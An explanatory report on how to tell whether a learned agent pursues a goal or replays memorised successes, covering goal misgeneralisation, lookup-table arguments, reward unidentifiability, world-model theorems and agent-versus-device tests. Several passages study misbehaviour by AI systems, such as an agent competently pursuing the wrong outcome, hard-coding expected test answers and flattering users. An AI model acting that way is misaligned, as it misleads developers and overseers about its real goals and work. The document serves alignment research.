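# Goal pursuit and memorised success: how to tell them apart in learned agents, and why it matters for alignment

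## What it means to pursue a goal or to remember what worked

A learned agent is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Training mostly measures whether the agent succeeds, and an agent can succeed for different reasons. It may act to bring about some outcome and change its actions when that outcome requires different ones, or it may have stored, in some form, the actions that worked before and repeat them in similar situations. Researchers in animal learning, robotics and AI safety have all encountered this distinction, largely because the difference can stay invisible until the agent's surroundings change.

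Rohin Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the difference with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One uses the minimax algorithm to work out the best move from the board and the rules. The other looks up the board in a table that lists a move for every position. Both play identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching their moves. Shah then reverses the winning condition, so that three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program now loses to almost anybody.

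A minimax program follows every legal continuation of the current position to the end of the game and scores a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then carries the scores back one move at a time. A position takes the highest score among its continuations if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is, since a good opponent will pick that one. The program then plays a move with the highest score. A computer can do this in full for noughts and crosses, because the players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders.

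This procedure uses the winning condition only to score finished games. Suppose the program has two crosses in a line and the third square is empty. Filling that square scores +1 under the ordinary rules and −1 under the reversed rules, so when the rules are reversed, the search picks a different move without retraining. Whoever compiled the table presumably had winning in mind, as a commenter on Shah's post suggested, but the table contains only moves, so its entry for that board is still the third square.

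The minimax program adapts only because it reads the new rules. If the old winning condition were fixed in its code, it would search just as thoroughly but steer towards three in a row, which now loses. It would get there easily, because an opponent who knows the new rule has no reason to block.

### Terms

A *policy* is the rule, learned or written, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. Under the ordinary rules, Shah's two programs have the same policy but compute it differently. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that lead to more *reward*, a number that measures how well the system is doing at the task. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one run, such as a single game or trip through a maze.

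The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system met in training and how often each occurred. A situation is *out of distribution* when it differs systematically from those. A game under the reversed rule is out of distribution, but a new game under the usual rules is not. Shah's reversal is also, at least as a thought experiment, a *perturbation test*, in which an experimenter makes a controlled change to the situation to see whether the system adapts its behaviour or repeats it.

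*Goal pursuit* is behaviour that adapts to bring about the same outcome when the starting point, route or obstacles change. This is close to Shah's definition, under which an agent is goal-directed if people can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve the goal. The idea would be empty if anything could count as a goal. Shah thinks human well-being should count, while "follow this particular policy" and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, though he says he has no theory of where to draw the line. The definition doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. An agent that searches over actions for the best one will usually be goal-directed, but an agent that picks actions starting with the letter A could also use search, and many people pursue goals without computing their actions from an explicit goal in the brain.

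*Stored cases* are remembered situations or action sequences that succeeded, which the system replays when something similar appears. The most explicit form is a *lookup table*, which gives an action for each listed situation. Control is *open-loop* when the system plays out a fixed action sequence whatever happens, and *closed-loop* when it responds to what it observes at each step. A system that uses stored cases can be closed-loop. Shah's lookup table, for example, has a reply to each of the opponent's moves.

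### Four things a successful learner may have acquired

Suppose a robot has learned to carry parcels from the front door of an office building to the accounts department. Throughout its training, accounts was at the far end of the corridor. The reward was correct, because the robot received it only when a parcel reached accounts.

The robot may have acquired the *intended goal*, the one its designers meant to instil, which is to get parcels to accounts. It may have acquired another goal that coincided with this one in training, such as getting to the far end of the corridor. It may have *heuristics*, partial rules that cover many cases without representing the outcome they serve, such as keeping the wall on the right, turning away from glass doors and slowing down near people. Or it may have stored cases, such as "forward twenty metres, left, forward four, release". Any of these could earn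 full reward in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explains the reason in ordinary machine learning terms. Training searches the functions a network can compute, one for each setting θ of its adjustable numbers, for one that scores well on the training data. If two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both score well there but behave differently on later data, the training score gives no ground for preferring either. Which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies to learn some functions rather than others, and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

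*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) suggests that whether an agent memorises what worked or learns something more robust depends a great deal on how varied its training is. With too little variety, reinforcement learning tends to memorise simple action sequences that work in training and fail elsewhere. A robot that always starts at the same door and meets an empty corridor needs only such a sequence. More variety pushes the learner towards more robust skills, but it has to be the right kind. A thousand different obstacle courses will teach the robot to get round obstacles, but if the accounts office never moves, they leave open whether the robot is heading for the office or just for that spot in the building.

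This report uses *behavioural goal* to mean the outcome that best predicts what a system does. Langosco and colleagues call this the behavioural objective, the goal that the system appears to pursue. They expect it will often be a stand-in that is easier to learn than the intended goal, because it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent signs of progress. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, though humans tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. How far developers can predict the behavioural goal from the training history is still a research question. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies it using over 100 training pipelines.

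The possibilities lead to different behaviour when something changes. The table gives the simplest prediction for each, assuming that the robot can perceive the change or is told about it.

| What the robot acquired | It starts somewhere else | Something blocks the usual route | Accounts moves | Accounts no longer wants parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | Reaches accounts | Finds a detour | Goes to the new office | Stops delivering |
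| Coinciding goal (end of the corridor) | Reaches the end of the corridor | Finds a detour | Goes to the old office | Carries on |
| Heuristics | Arrives if the rules still fit | Gets round familiar kinds of obstacle | Arrives if the rules happen to lead there | Carries on |
| Stored cases | Replays a familiar run, and often misses | Stalls or collides | Goes to the old office | Carries on |

In the final column, the outcome is still available but no longer has any value. Only the robot with the intended goal has a reason to respond, because only its behaviour depends on whether accounts wants the parcels. The others would need further training to change their behaviour.

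No single column separates all four rows. If an experimenter only moves accounts, the robot that heads for the end of the corridor and the robot that replays a route both go to the old office. If the experimenter also changes the starting point or blocks a passage, the first robot still reaches the old office but the second goes astray. An experimenter who varies only starts and routes may mistake the coinciding goal for the intended one. The heuristics row is the least satisfactory because its predictions depend on which rules the robot has, and a large enough set of rules can imitate any of the other rows for a while. Replay is a real possibility in current machines. When researchers altered the tasks of a robot policy in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), 69% of 381 runs followed a familiar behaviour.

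A system that fails out of distribution may stop acting competently, which is a *capability failure*, or it may competently pursue an outcome other than the intended one, which is *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues show both in the same agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new bot past the obstacles and was penalised repeatedly. Its goal had misgeneralised even though it had only ever been rewarded for the correct order.

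Their definition is stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues in one respect, because it requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They test this by asking whether a little tuning would make the system achieve it. If the system isn't capable, they call this a capability failure. They do not require the system to represent the goal internally. Researchers who want to look for such a representation can use a *probe*, a small model trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output.

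### From replaying a plan to making one

The rows of the table are convenient points on a range. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an online dialogue with Matt MacDermott about what highly capable AI systems will be like inside, Jeremy Gillen describes a spectrum from memorising plans to planning on the spot. A program at one end repeats an exact sequence of actions it has memorised, while a program at the other end chooses every action afresh by reasoning back from the desired outcome to the action most likely to produce it. In between, systems memorise patterns at higher and higher levels, and each step up lets them cope with situations less like those in training. The parcel robot might go from "twenty metres, then left" to "follow the corridor to the last door", and then to "if a door is locked, look for another way round". Gillen places the pattern of noticing that some knowledge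 is missing and taking steps to get it well along the spectrum towards planning.

Where a system falls on this spectrum is separate from which goal it has. A robot can plan just as cleverly to reach the end of the corridor as to reach the accounts department.

MacDermott doubts that a whole system can be placed on a single scale between goal pursuit and memorised success. A system could choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead search and its jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without regard to their effect. It could also know a great deal about a subject without using that knowledge when it plans. Gillen accepts this for less capable systems but expects more capable ones to plan with more of what they know, since a system that can do original research must be good at finding whatever knowledge its plans require. They also differ on what growing capability consists of, and this underlies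 the disagreement. Gillen thinks search matters most where an obstacle is really new, because stored answers help least there. MacDermott thinks learning stores the results of more and more useful computation, so a very capable system might rely on memory more than a weak one, with the remembered pieces combining into behaviour that looks like planning. The dialogue does not settle the disagreement, but the possibility of a system that searches in chess and repeats jokes from memory seems hard to deny, and it means we can learn little about one domain from a perturbation test in another.

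For Gillen, the evidence of planning is that an agent stays on course for an outcome when new obstacles appear. Later in the dialogue he adds that observers cannot judge this from behaviour alone. They need to know the agent's history, because a detour that looks inventive may be one it has made before, and they need to see it get past a diverse range of obstacles.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* (2020) explores whether goal pursuit needs a *world model*, information inside a system about how actions change its surroundings. It compares Shah's minimax player to model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns such a model and tries out actions in it. It compares the table player to model-free learning, in which the agent learns only from direct experience. Shah replied that model-free systems can look fairly goal-directed too, such as the board-game program AlphaZero with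 its tree search removed, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. He sees a smooth spectrum rather than a clean division.

A much simpler case from the same discussion is an agent that gets through mazes by the right-hand rule, walking with its right hand always on the wall. It has no map and no representation of the exit, and it reacts only to the wall beside it. Yet it gets out of any simply connected maze (one whose walls all join up), wherever it starts and wherever the exit is. "It is heading for the exit" is therefore a useful description of the agent, and a far shorter one than a list of its turns. But if the target is beside a free-standing block of wall in the middle of the maze, the agent may circle the outer wall for ever. Describing a purely reactive system by a goal can therefore predict its behaviour well over a wide range of situations and then abruptly fail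 outside that range.

Similar questions arise about the motives of far more capable systems. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) point out that an AI that pursues reward for its own sake, an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal and an AI with a mixture of context-dependent habits could all behave in the way reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) uses the word "kludges" for mixtures of motives that together produce such behaviour. The examples in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* include writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program and flattering the user. A kludge is somewhere between heuristics and a collection of small wrong goals, which is another reason not to treat the four rows as completely separate categories.

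Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, care which of the four possibilities is true because each fails differently, and only in some does the system remain competent when it fails. A robot that replays stored cases will often stall, which somebody will notice, while one with a coinciding goal will work smoothly and take the parcels to the wrong place. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of what earns reward. Improving the first should make the system less prone to incompetence, but if the second is biased, the system will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Good test results may not show developers which case they are dealing with. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation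 of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues (2026) warn that success becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems grow more capable, since a system with the wrong objective may be helpful only because helpfulness serves that objective.

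## What behaviour can and cannot reveal in principle

Suppose an agent has to reach a goal cell in an open 10-by-10 grid by moving up, down, left or right. The agent can be in any of the 100 cells and the goal in any of the other 99, so there are 9,900 possible pairs of positions. A deterministic policy always makes the same move in the same situation, so it assigns one of the four moves to each pair.

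If the goal stays in the top right corner throughout training, the agent can meet at most 99 of these pairs. If it learns to reach the corner from every cell, its training record determines its moves for those 99 pairs but not for the other 9,801, so 4⁹⁸⁰¹ deterministic policies match the record and have a perfect training score. They include a policy that always heads for the goal, one that always heads for the top right corner, and one that moves left whenever the goal is somewhere new.

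Hardly any of the policies that pass training would cope with a new goal. Two of the four moves bring the agent closer if the goal is in a different row and a different column, and otherwise only one does, so only about one in 10³⁴⁸⁷ of these policies moves closer to the goal in every new pair. Including policies that get there by a detour raises the fraction, but it remains tiny. An agent whose policy was picked at random from this set would almost certainly fail. But training doesn't pick at random, because a network's inductive biases make some policies much likelier than others. Neither the count nor a perfect training score is therefore evidence of whether a particular agent has memorised its training cases.

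### The argument from short descriptions

People usually credit an agent with a goal because the goal explains a lot of behaviour in very few words. Writing the full table for the grid takes two bits for each pair, or 19,800 bits. The rule "if the goal is in another column, step towards that column; otherwise step towards its row" takes 720 bits even in plain English, at eight bits a character. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the table grows to about 200 million bits while the rule stays the same. As Armstrong and Mindermann note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a reward function is usually a much shorter description of a task than a policy is, especially when the task takes planning.

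Suppose an experimenter now moves the goal 20 times, and the agent moves closer to it every time. The rule predicts all 20 moves. A table filled in at random would match each move at most half the time, so the chance of it matching all 20 is less than one in a million. Bayesian and entropy-based measures turn this comparison into a formal test.

The argument counts against arbitrary tables, but it doesn't favour the intended goal over another goal that coincided with it. "Go to the top right corner" is about as short as "go to the goal", since naming one cell out of 100 takes only seven bits.

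A short description of a policy also does not reveal how the agent stores it. A table whose 9,900 entries all follow a rule has the same short description as the rule, because anyone who knows the rule can regenerate the table. In a grid this small, an agent could pass every test by looking up each move.

### A table with an answer for everything

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), took this possibility to its limit. He considers all the conversations that two people could type in an hour, which are finite in number because people can type only finitely many strings in that time. A large team of programmers picks out every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible and records these on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence,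 B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on. To keep the replies convincing, the programmers might decide at each point what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

This machine would give a sensible reply to anything the interrogator might type. Block nevertheless thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that the only intelligence it exhibits is its programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The brilliance of the man's games is no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block also extends the argument from conversation to behaviour in general. A robot whose senses have limited resolution can perceive only finitely many sequences of inputs in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a suitable action for each.

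Shah's table covered only one version of noughts and crosses, whereas Block's robot has an entry for everything that can happen during the period its table covers, so no perturbation test in that period would reveal that it relies on a table. This report defines goal pursuit by behaviour, so the robot would count as pursuing goals. Someone who thinks that having a goal requires a certain kind of internal process, as Block thinks intelligence does, would disagree. That disagreement matters for predicting the robot's behaviour only where the entries run out. Block accepts that they do, since his machine cannot discuss the latest news unless the programmers keep updating it.

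Block's argument requires only that his machine be possible in principle. If an interrogator had just 1,000 possible remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need 10⁹⁰ branches, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that copes with so many situations must use something far more compact than a list. Size doesn't rule out memorisation in the grid, because its whole table fits in 2.5 kilobytes, which even a small network might store. If an environment is small enough for researchers to test exhaustively, an agent may also be able to memorise it.

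### Goals that fit any behaviour

Any behaviour maximises the expected value of some *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah thinks this is why a natural definition of goal pursuit, maximising the expected value of some utility function, fails to capture the behaviour people worry about. Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple recipe for finding such a function. For a policy π, the reward is 1 whenever the agent does what π would do and 0 otherwise. The policy π then earns the highest possible reward, even if all it does is walk into a wall.

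For an arbitrary table in the grid, this reward function just repeats the table, listing all 9,900 moves as things to reward. Requiring a goal to be much shorter than the behaviour it explains would exclude that case, but not "always move left", which is short both as a policy and as a reward for moving left. So it seems that a goal must concern outcomes and not just the agent's own moves.

Armstrong and Mindermann mainly study a harder version of the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent chooses well. Humans often choose badly, so Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward function and p is its *planner*, whatever turns the reward function into a policy. The pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) =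 π.

Three descriptions fit the deliveries made by the parcel robot from the previous section. It may want parcels to reach accounts and be planning well. It may want them to go anywhere else and be planning as badly as possible. Or it may want nothing, and its planner produces the same route whatever the reward. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. Watching the agent in more environments does not help, since an observer can extend each description to cover what it does there.

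Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible description may not be the simplest. They measure a description's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with the policy. Applying p to R yields π, which takes only a short extra program.
2. From π, another short program can build the planner that always outputs π and combine it with a reward of zero everywhere.
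3. This degenerate pair, in which the reward explains nothing, is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

The same goes for a greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, combined with a reward for doing what π does. Simplicity doesn't rule out the perverse robot either. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back adds only a few symbols, so "wants parcels in accounts and plans well" is about as simple as its reversed version.

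These results assume a programming language in which such operations are short, which seems a mild requirement. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the description of a human that most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate descriptions over the reasonable one.

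How much this matters depends on what the observer wants to do. A program that tried to serve a person by maximising an inferred reward could go badly wrong, because whichever compatible pair it chose, it could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible. The ambiguity doesn't matter to an observer who only wants to predict behaviour already covered by the known policy, because every compatible pair predicts the same actions. But the predictions can differ if something changes the planner. Further training that improved the robot's planning would make the sensible robot more reliable, but would make the perverse one send its parcels elsewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what rational behaviour looks like, which they cannot get from the behaviour itself. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree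 about what others want.

### What new environments can settle

If an experimenter assumes that the agent chooses optimally, new environments become very informative. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out which ambiguities remain. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change what an optimal agent does in any environment, so the choice of scale is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same goal as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Experiments also cannot rule out that the agent values all states equally, since any behaviour would be optimal for such an agent. Amin and Singh call this *representational unidentifiability*.

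*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the experimenter has watched the agent in too few environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes a shortest path to cell x. It may value only x, or it may also value a cell y that lies on the way. Rearranging the walls shows that it also values y. In another maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which shows how its values for the two cells compare.

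An experimenter who could make any action lead to any state would need few environments to work out how much an agent values each state. Amin and Singh's method first gives the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can contain many such choices, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the most valued state, and the same process finds the least valued. The experimenter then offers a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until they match that state's value. For 100 states, this takes about seven experiments to find the best, seven to find the worst, and seven to place all the others to within a hundredth of the range between them.

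Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged at least one cell's reward by more than 5.

If rewards depend only on states, an observer cannot explain an agent's behaviour by assuming that it is rewarded for whatever action it takes. An experimenter can therefore detect an agent that merely repeats actions. Suppose the agent can stay in state s or switch to state t, and it stays. The experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions. If the agent still takes the same action, it ends up in t, and the only rewards that fit both choices make s and t equally good. If the same happens with other pairs of states, only a constant reward fits, which means the agent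 has no goal. This conclusion assumes that the agent is optimal. Without that assumption, the observer could always say that the agent has a goal but plans badly.

### What an agent must know to succeed widely

Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from an environment and a policy. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems about the third case, inferring the environment from an agent's goals and policy. If this is possible, the policy must contain information about how the environment works.

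Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally linked variables. Their example is a doctor who assesses patients' risk and then moves to a ward where the patients have all had some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but gets no chance to practise on the new patients. More formally, the theorem needs these assumptions:

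- The agent sees some of the variables, and its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the outcome.
- The observer knows how much each combination of decision and outcome is worth.
- The best policy depends on how the variables are distributed, so no fixed policy is best everywhere.
- The agent does well after every *local intervention*, a change to one variable that takes no account of the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. It knows which change has occurred.

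If the agent's policy is optimal after all these changes, then for almost all such environments its decisions determine the full causal model of everything that affects the outcome, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned environments in which some variable makes no difference to expected utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the optimum, its decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model lets an agent work out good policies after such changes.

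The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that treating a patient is better than not treating by an unknown amount a after one change to the ward, and worse by an amount b after another. If the first change occurs with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, an optimal doctor treats as long as qa is greater than (1 − q)b. The value of q at which the doctor stops treating gives the ratio of a to b. With enough of these switching points, the observer can solve for the probabilities in the causal model.

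In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment the same and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent sees the state fully and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest series. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

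They then show how to extract a world model from the policy. The term has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, and people also use it for learned simulators and models that generate video. Here it means an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

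For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 when n = 11, 0.07 when n = 101 and 0.02 when n = 1,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it achieves long enough goals at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate. Rare transitions are an exception, because when P is small the error can be large relative to it.

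The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Imagine a door that opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives the agent an either-or goal over ten pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The agent has to pursue one or the other, and its actions show which. When r is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance of success, so an optimal agent pursues that. When r is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance, so the agent switches. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer can tell that the door opens roughly 70% of the time without ever seeing it. Longer series of pushes give a finer estimate.

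This also explains why the result does not apply to agents with only one-step goals. Suppose an agent has to open the door at once and can press either of two buttons. It should press the left one whether the left and right buttons work 90% and 20% of the time or 51% and 50%. It needs to know which button is more likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's policy for such goals places no useful limit on any individual probability. An agent that only has to choose the next step well therefore does not need a world model in their sense.

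They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents broke the theorem's assumptions, because they failed some goals completely at every goal depth. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

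An agent that passes every test with a new goal may still fail when its environment changes. Richens and colleagues describe an environment with two variables, X and Y, in which X affects Y within a single time step. An agent can be optimal for every goal there without knowing whether X causes Y or Y causes X, because both fit the same transition probabilities. But the direction matters if someone then intervenes on X.

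### Information in a policy and planning with it

Both theorems prove that the policy encodes a world model. As Richens and colleagues say explicitly, the theorems do not show that the agent uses this model to plan. The proofs treat the policy as a function from situations and goals to actions, and a large enough lookup table is such a function.

Anyone who knows that moves in the grid always have the same effect could draw the whole map from the full table of 9,900 moves, using only the entries in which the goal is next to the agent. For example, if the entry for "agent in cell 1, goal in cell 2" is "right", then moving right from cell 1 leads to cell 2. But the agent that uses the table only ever looks up one entry at a time. As with Block's machine, it was whoever compiled the table who found out how the world works.

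The theorems do show that an agent that has stored a few routes and knows nothing else about its environment cannot do well at every goal up to a large depth. The storage argument against Block's machine applies here too. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are up to 10²⁰ histories of ten steps, and a full table would need an entry for each combination of history and goal. A trained network that performs well across that many histories and goals must hold the information in a more compact form. That form might be a model that it plans with or a good set of heuristics. Telling which it is requires other evidence, such as signs of planning in the network's activations.

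The 2025 theorem also does not establish what the agent will pursue when nobody gives it a goal, or when it misunderstands the one it gets. The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at goals the observer supplies.

### Predicting a competent agent under a shift

Suppose an observer knows what an agent is trying to achieve, and knows that the agent plans with a causal model and understands exactly what effects its decisions have in the training environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that the observer may still be unable to predict what the agent will do in other environments.

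Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The patients belong to five equally common hidden types, two of which have a particular blood pressure reading. The system then moves to a clinic where a second drug gives every patient that reading. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that make the same predictions about everything observed in training but different predictions about the new clinic.

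| Setting | Expected success of treatment 0 | Expected success of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| New clinic, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| New clinic, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The models can disagree because nobody observed during training how the other three types respond to treatment when they have that reading. Two competent systems with the same goal could each learn a different model and still behave identically in training. In the new clinic, the system that had learned the first model would prescribe treatment 1, and the system that had learned the second would prescribe treatment 0.

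Behaviour in training still gives some information. Without any data, the difference between the success rates that the system expects from treatment 1 and treatment 0 could be anything from −1 to 1. The training data narrow it to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition for when an observer can exclude at least one decision after a variable is set to a known value. Roughly, the condition is easier to meet if that value was common in training. If the system knows only that some variable has changed, and nobody knows how, the range goes back to −1 to 1 and the observer can't exclude any decision.

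Watching the agent in several environments narrows the range, as does knowing something about which variables cause which. This fits with Richens and Everitt's theorem, in which an observer can recover the entire causal model after seeing the agent's decisions under every change, though by then the observer has already seen the decisions that needed predicting. The ranges cover every compatible model, however contrived, so someone with good reason to think that training favours certain models could predict more.

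Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction even harder. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own notion of recovery instead of the official marker, and that when the marker shows health, the system also judges the patient to have recovered at least 90% of the time. The guaranteed range for the difference between the treatments then widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the system's notion relates to the marker, the range is −1 to 1 again, however much training behaviour the observer studies.

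## Formal tests that compare a goal with a table of responses

An observer can calculate how probable an agent's moves would be if it were pursuing some goal or following some table of responses, then compare the two probabilities. Orseau, McGill and Legg built a test on this principle in *Agents and Devices* (2018), and Langosco and colleagues later used it to define goal misgeneralisation formally.

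The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished two ways of predicting a system. Under the physical stance, an observer predicts the system's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever serves its desires, given its beliefs. Newton's laws predict the path of a thrown stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

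Orseau and colleagues use the word *device* for a system described by its mapping from inputs to outputs, such as a lookup table or a set of heuristics, and *agent* for a system described by what it optimises. Since one system can fit both descriptions, their test compares how well each predicts the system's behaviour.

### From a run to a probability

The observer has a record of one run, consisting of the inputs the system received and the actions it took.

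1. Choose a set of devices d and give each a prior weight w_d. Average the probabilities that they assign to the recorded actions: D = Σ w_d · P(actions | inputs, d).
2. Choose a set of goals u with prior weights w_u. Average the probabilities that approximate optimisers of these goals assign to the same actions: A = Σ w_u · P(actions | inputs, u).
3. If agents and devices were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives P(agent | run) = A / (A + D).

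The averaging penalises flexible explanations. If the set contains a table for every possible behaviour, one table will predict the run perfectly, but its weight is so small that the average stays low.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated maze containing four coloured balloons. They steered a triangle around the maze by hand, rather than training an agent, and calculated what an observer should conclude.

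A device in this maze perceives only the kind of cell it is facing (empty, wall or one of the four balloons) and the direction of its last move. That makes 24 contexts, and with four possible moves in each, there are 4²⁴ deterministic devices, about 280 trillion. Devices may also act partly at random. Averaging over all of them gives a prediction rule. If the triangle has made the same move all k times it has been in a context, the probability that it will do so again is (k + 1)/(k + 4). This starts at 25% and reaches 79% after ten repetitions.

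For agents there are four possible goals, one per balloon. The program works out which moves are best for each goal from each cell. An agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and the observer averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If T⁺ of the T moves were among the best, the probability of the run for a given goal is

(product of 1/b over the best moves) × (product of 1/(4 − b) over the other moves) × 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

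where b is the number of equally good moves at that step and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. For a faultless run of 20 moves, each the only best one, this is 1/21. The goal has a prior weight of a quarter, so it contributes 1/84 to the average. Guessing at random would have produced the same run about once in a trillion attempts.

### Six runs in a maze

Orseau and colleagues report negative log likelihoods, −ln D and −ln A, so lower numbers mean better predictions. A gap of g between the two corresponds to odds of e^g to one. Random guessing scores ln 4, or about 1.39, per move.

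| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 moves | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 moves to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then goes to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

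For the circles, the agent description does worse than random guessing, which would score 34.7. For the direct run, the gap of 6.85 gives odds of about 940 to one in favour of an agent. The clumsy run to the blue balloon gives even higher odds, about 98,000 to one, because few aimless wanderers would get there. An observer can therefore have good evidence that a system is pursuing a goal even when it does so badly.

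The wall-following figures do not match the posterior probability published beside them, but either way the odds in favour of a device are at least 30 million to one.

The result for the run with two balloons depends on an extra assumption, that agents sometimes switch goals. Orseau and colleagues set the probability of a switch at step t to 1/(t + 1). Without switching, the agent's figure rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the same moves become evidence for a device.

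The random run gets a 92% probability of being a device, although guessing at random would have scored 138.6, which is lower, and therefore better, than either description. The test only compares the two sets of explanations, so a verdict of "device" can mean either that a table fits well or that neither tables nor goals fit well and the goals fit slightly worse.

### A stored route, on and off its course

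Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation with these two averages. It occurs when a policy earns low reward out of distribution while A is greater than D on average over its runs there. Comparing A with D distinguishes it from a capability failure, which also earns low reward.

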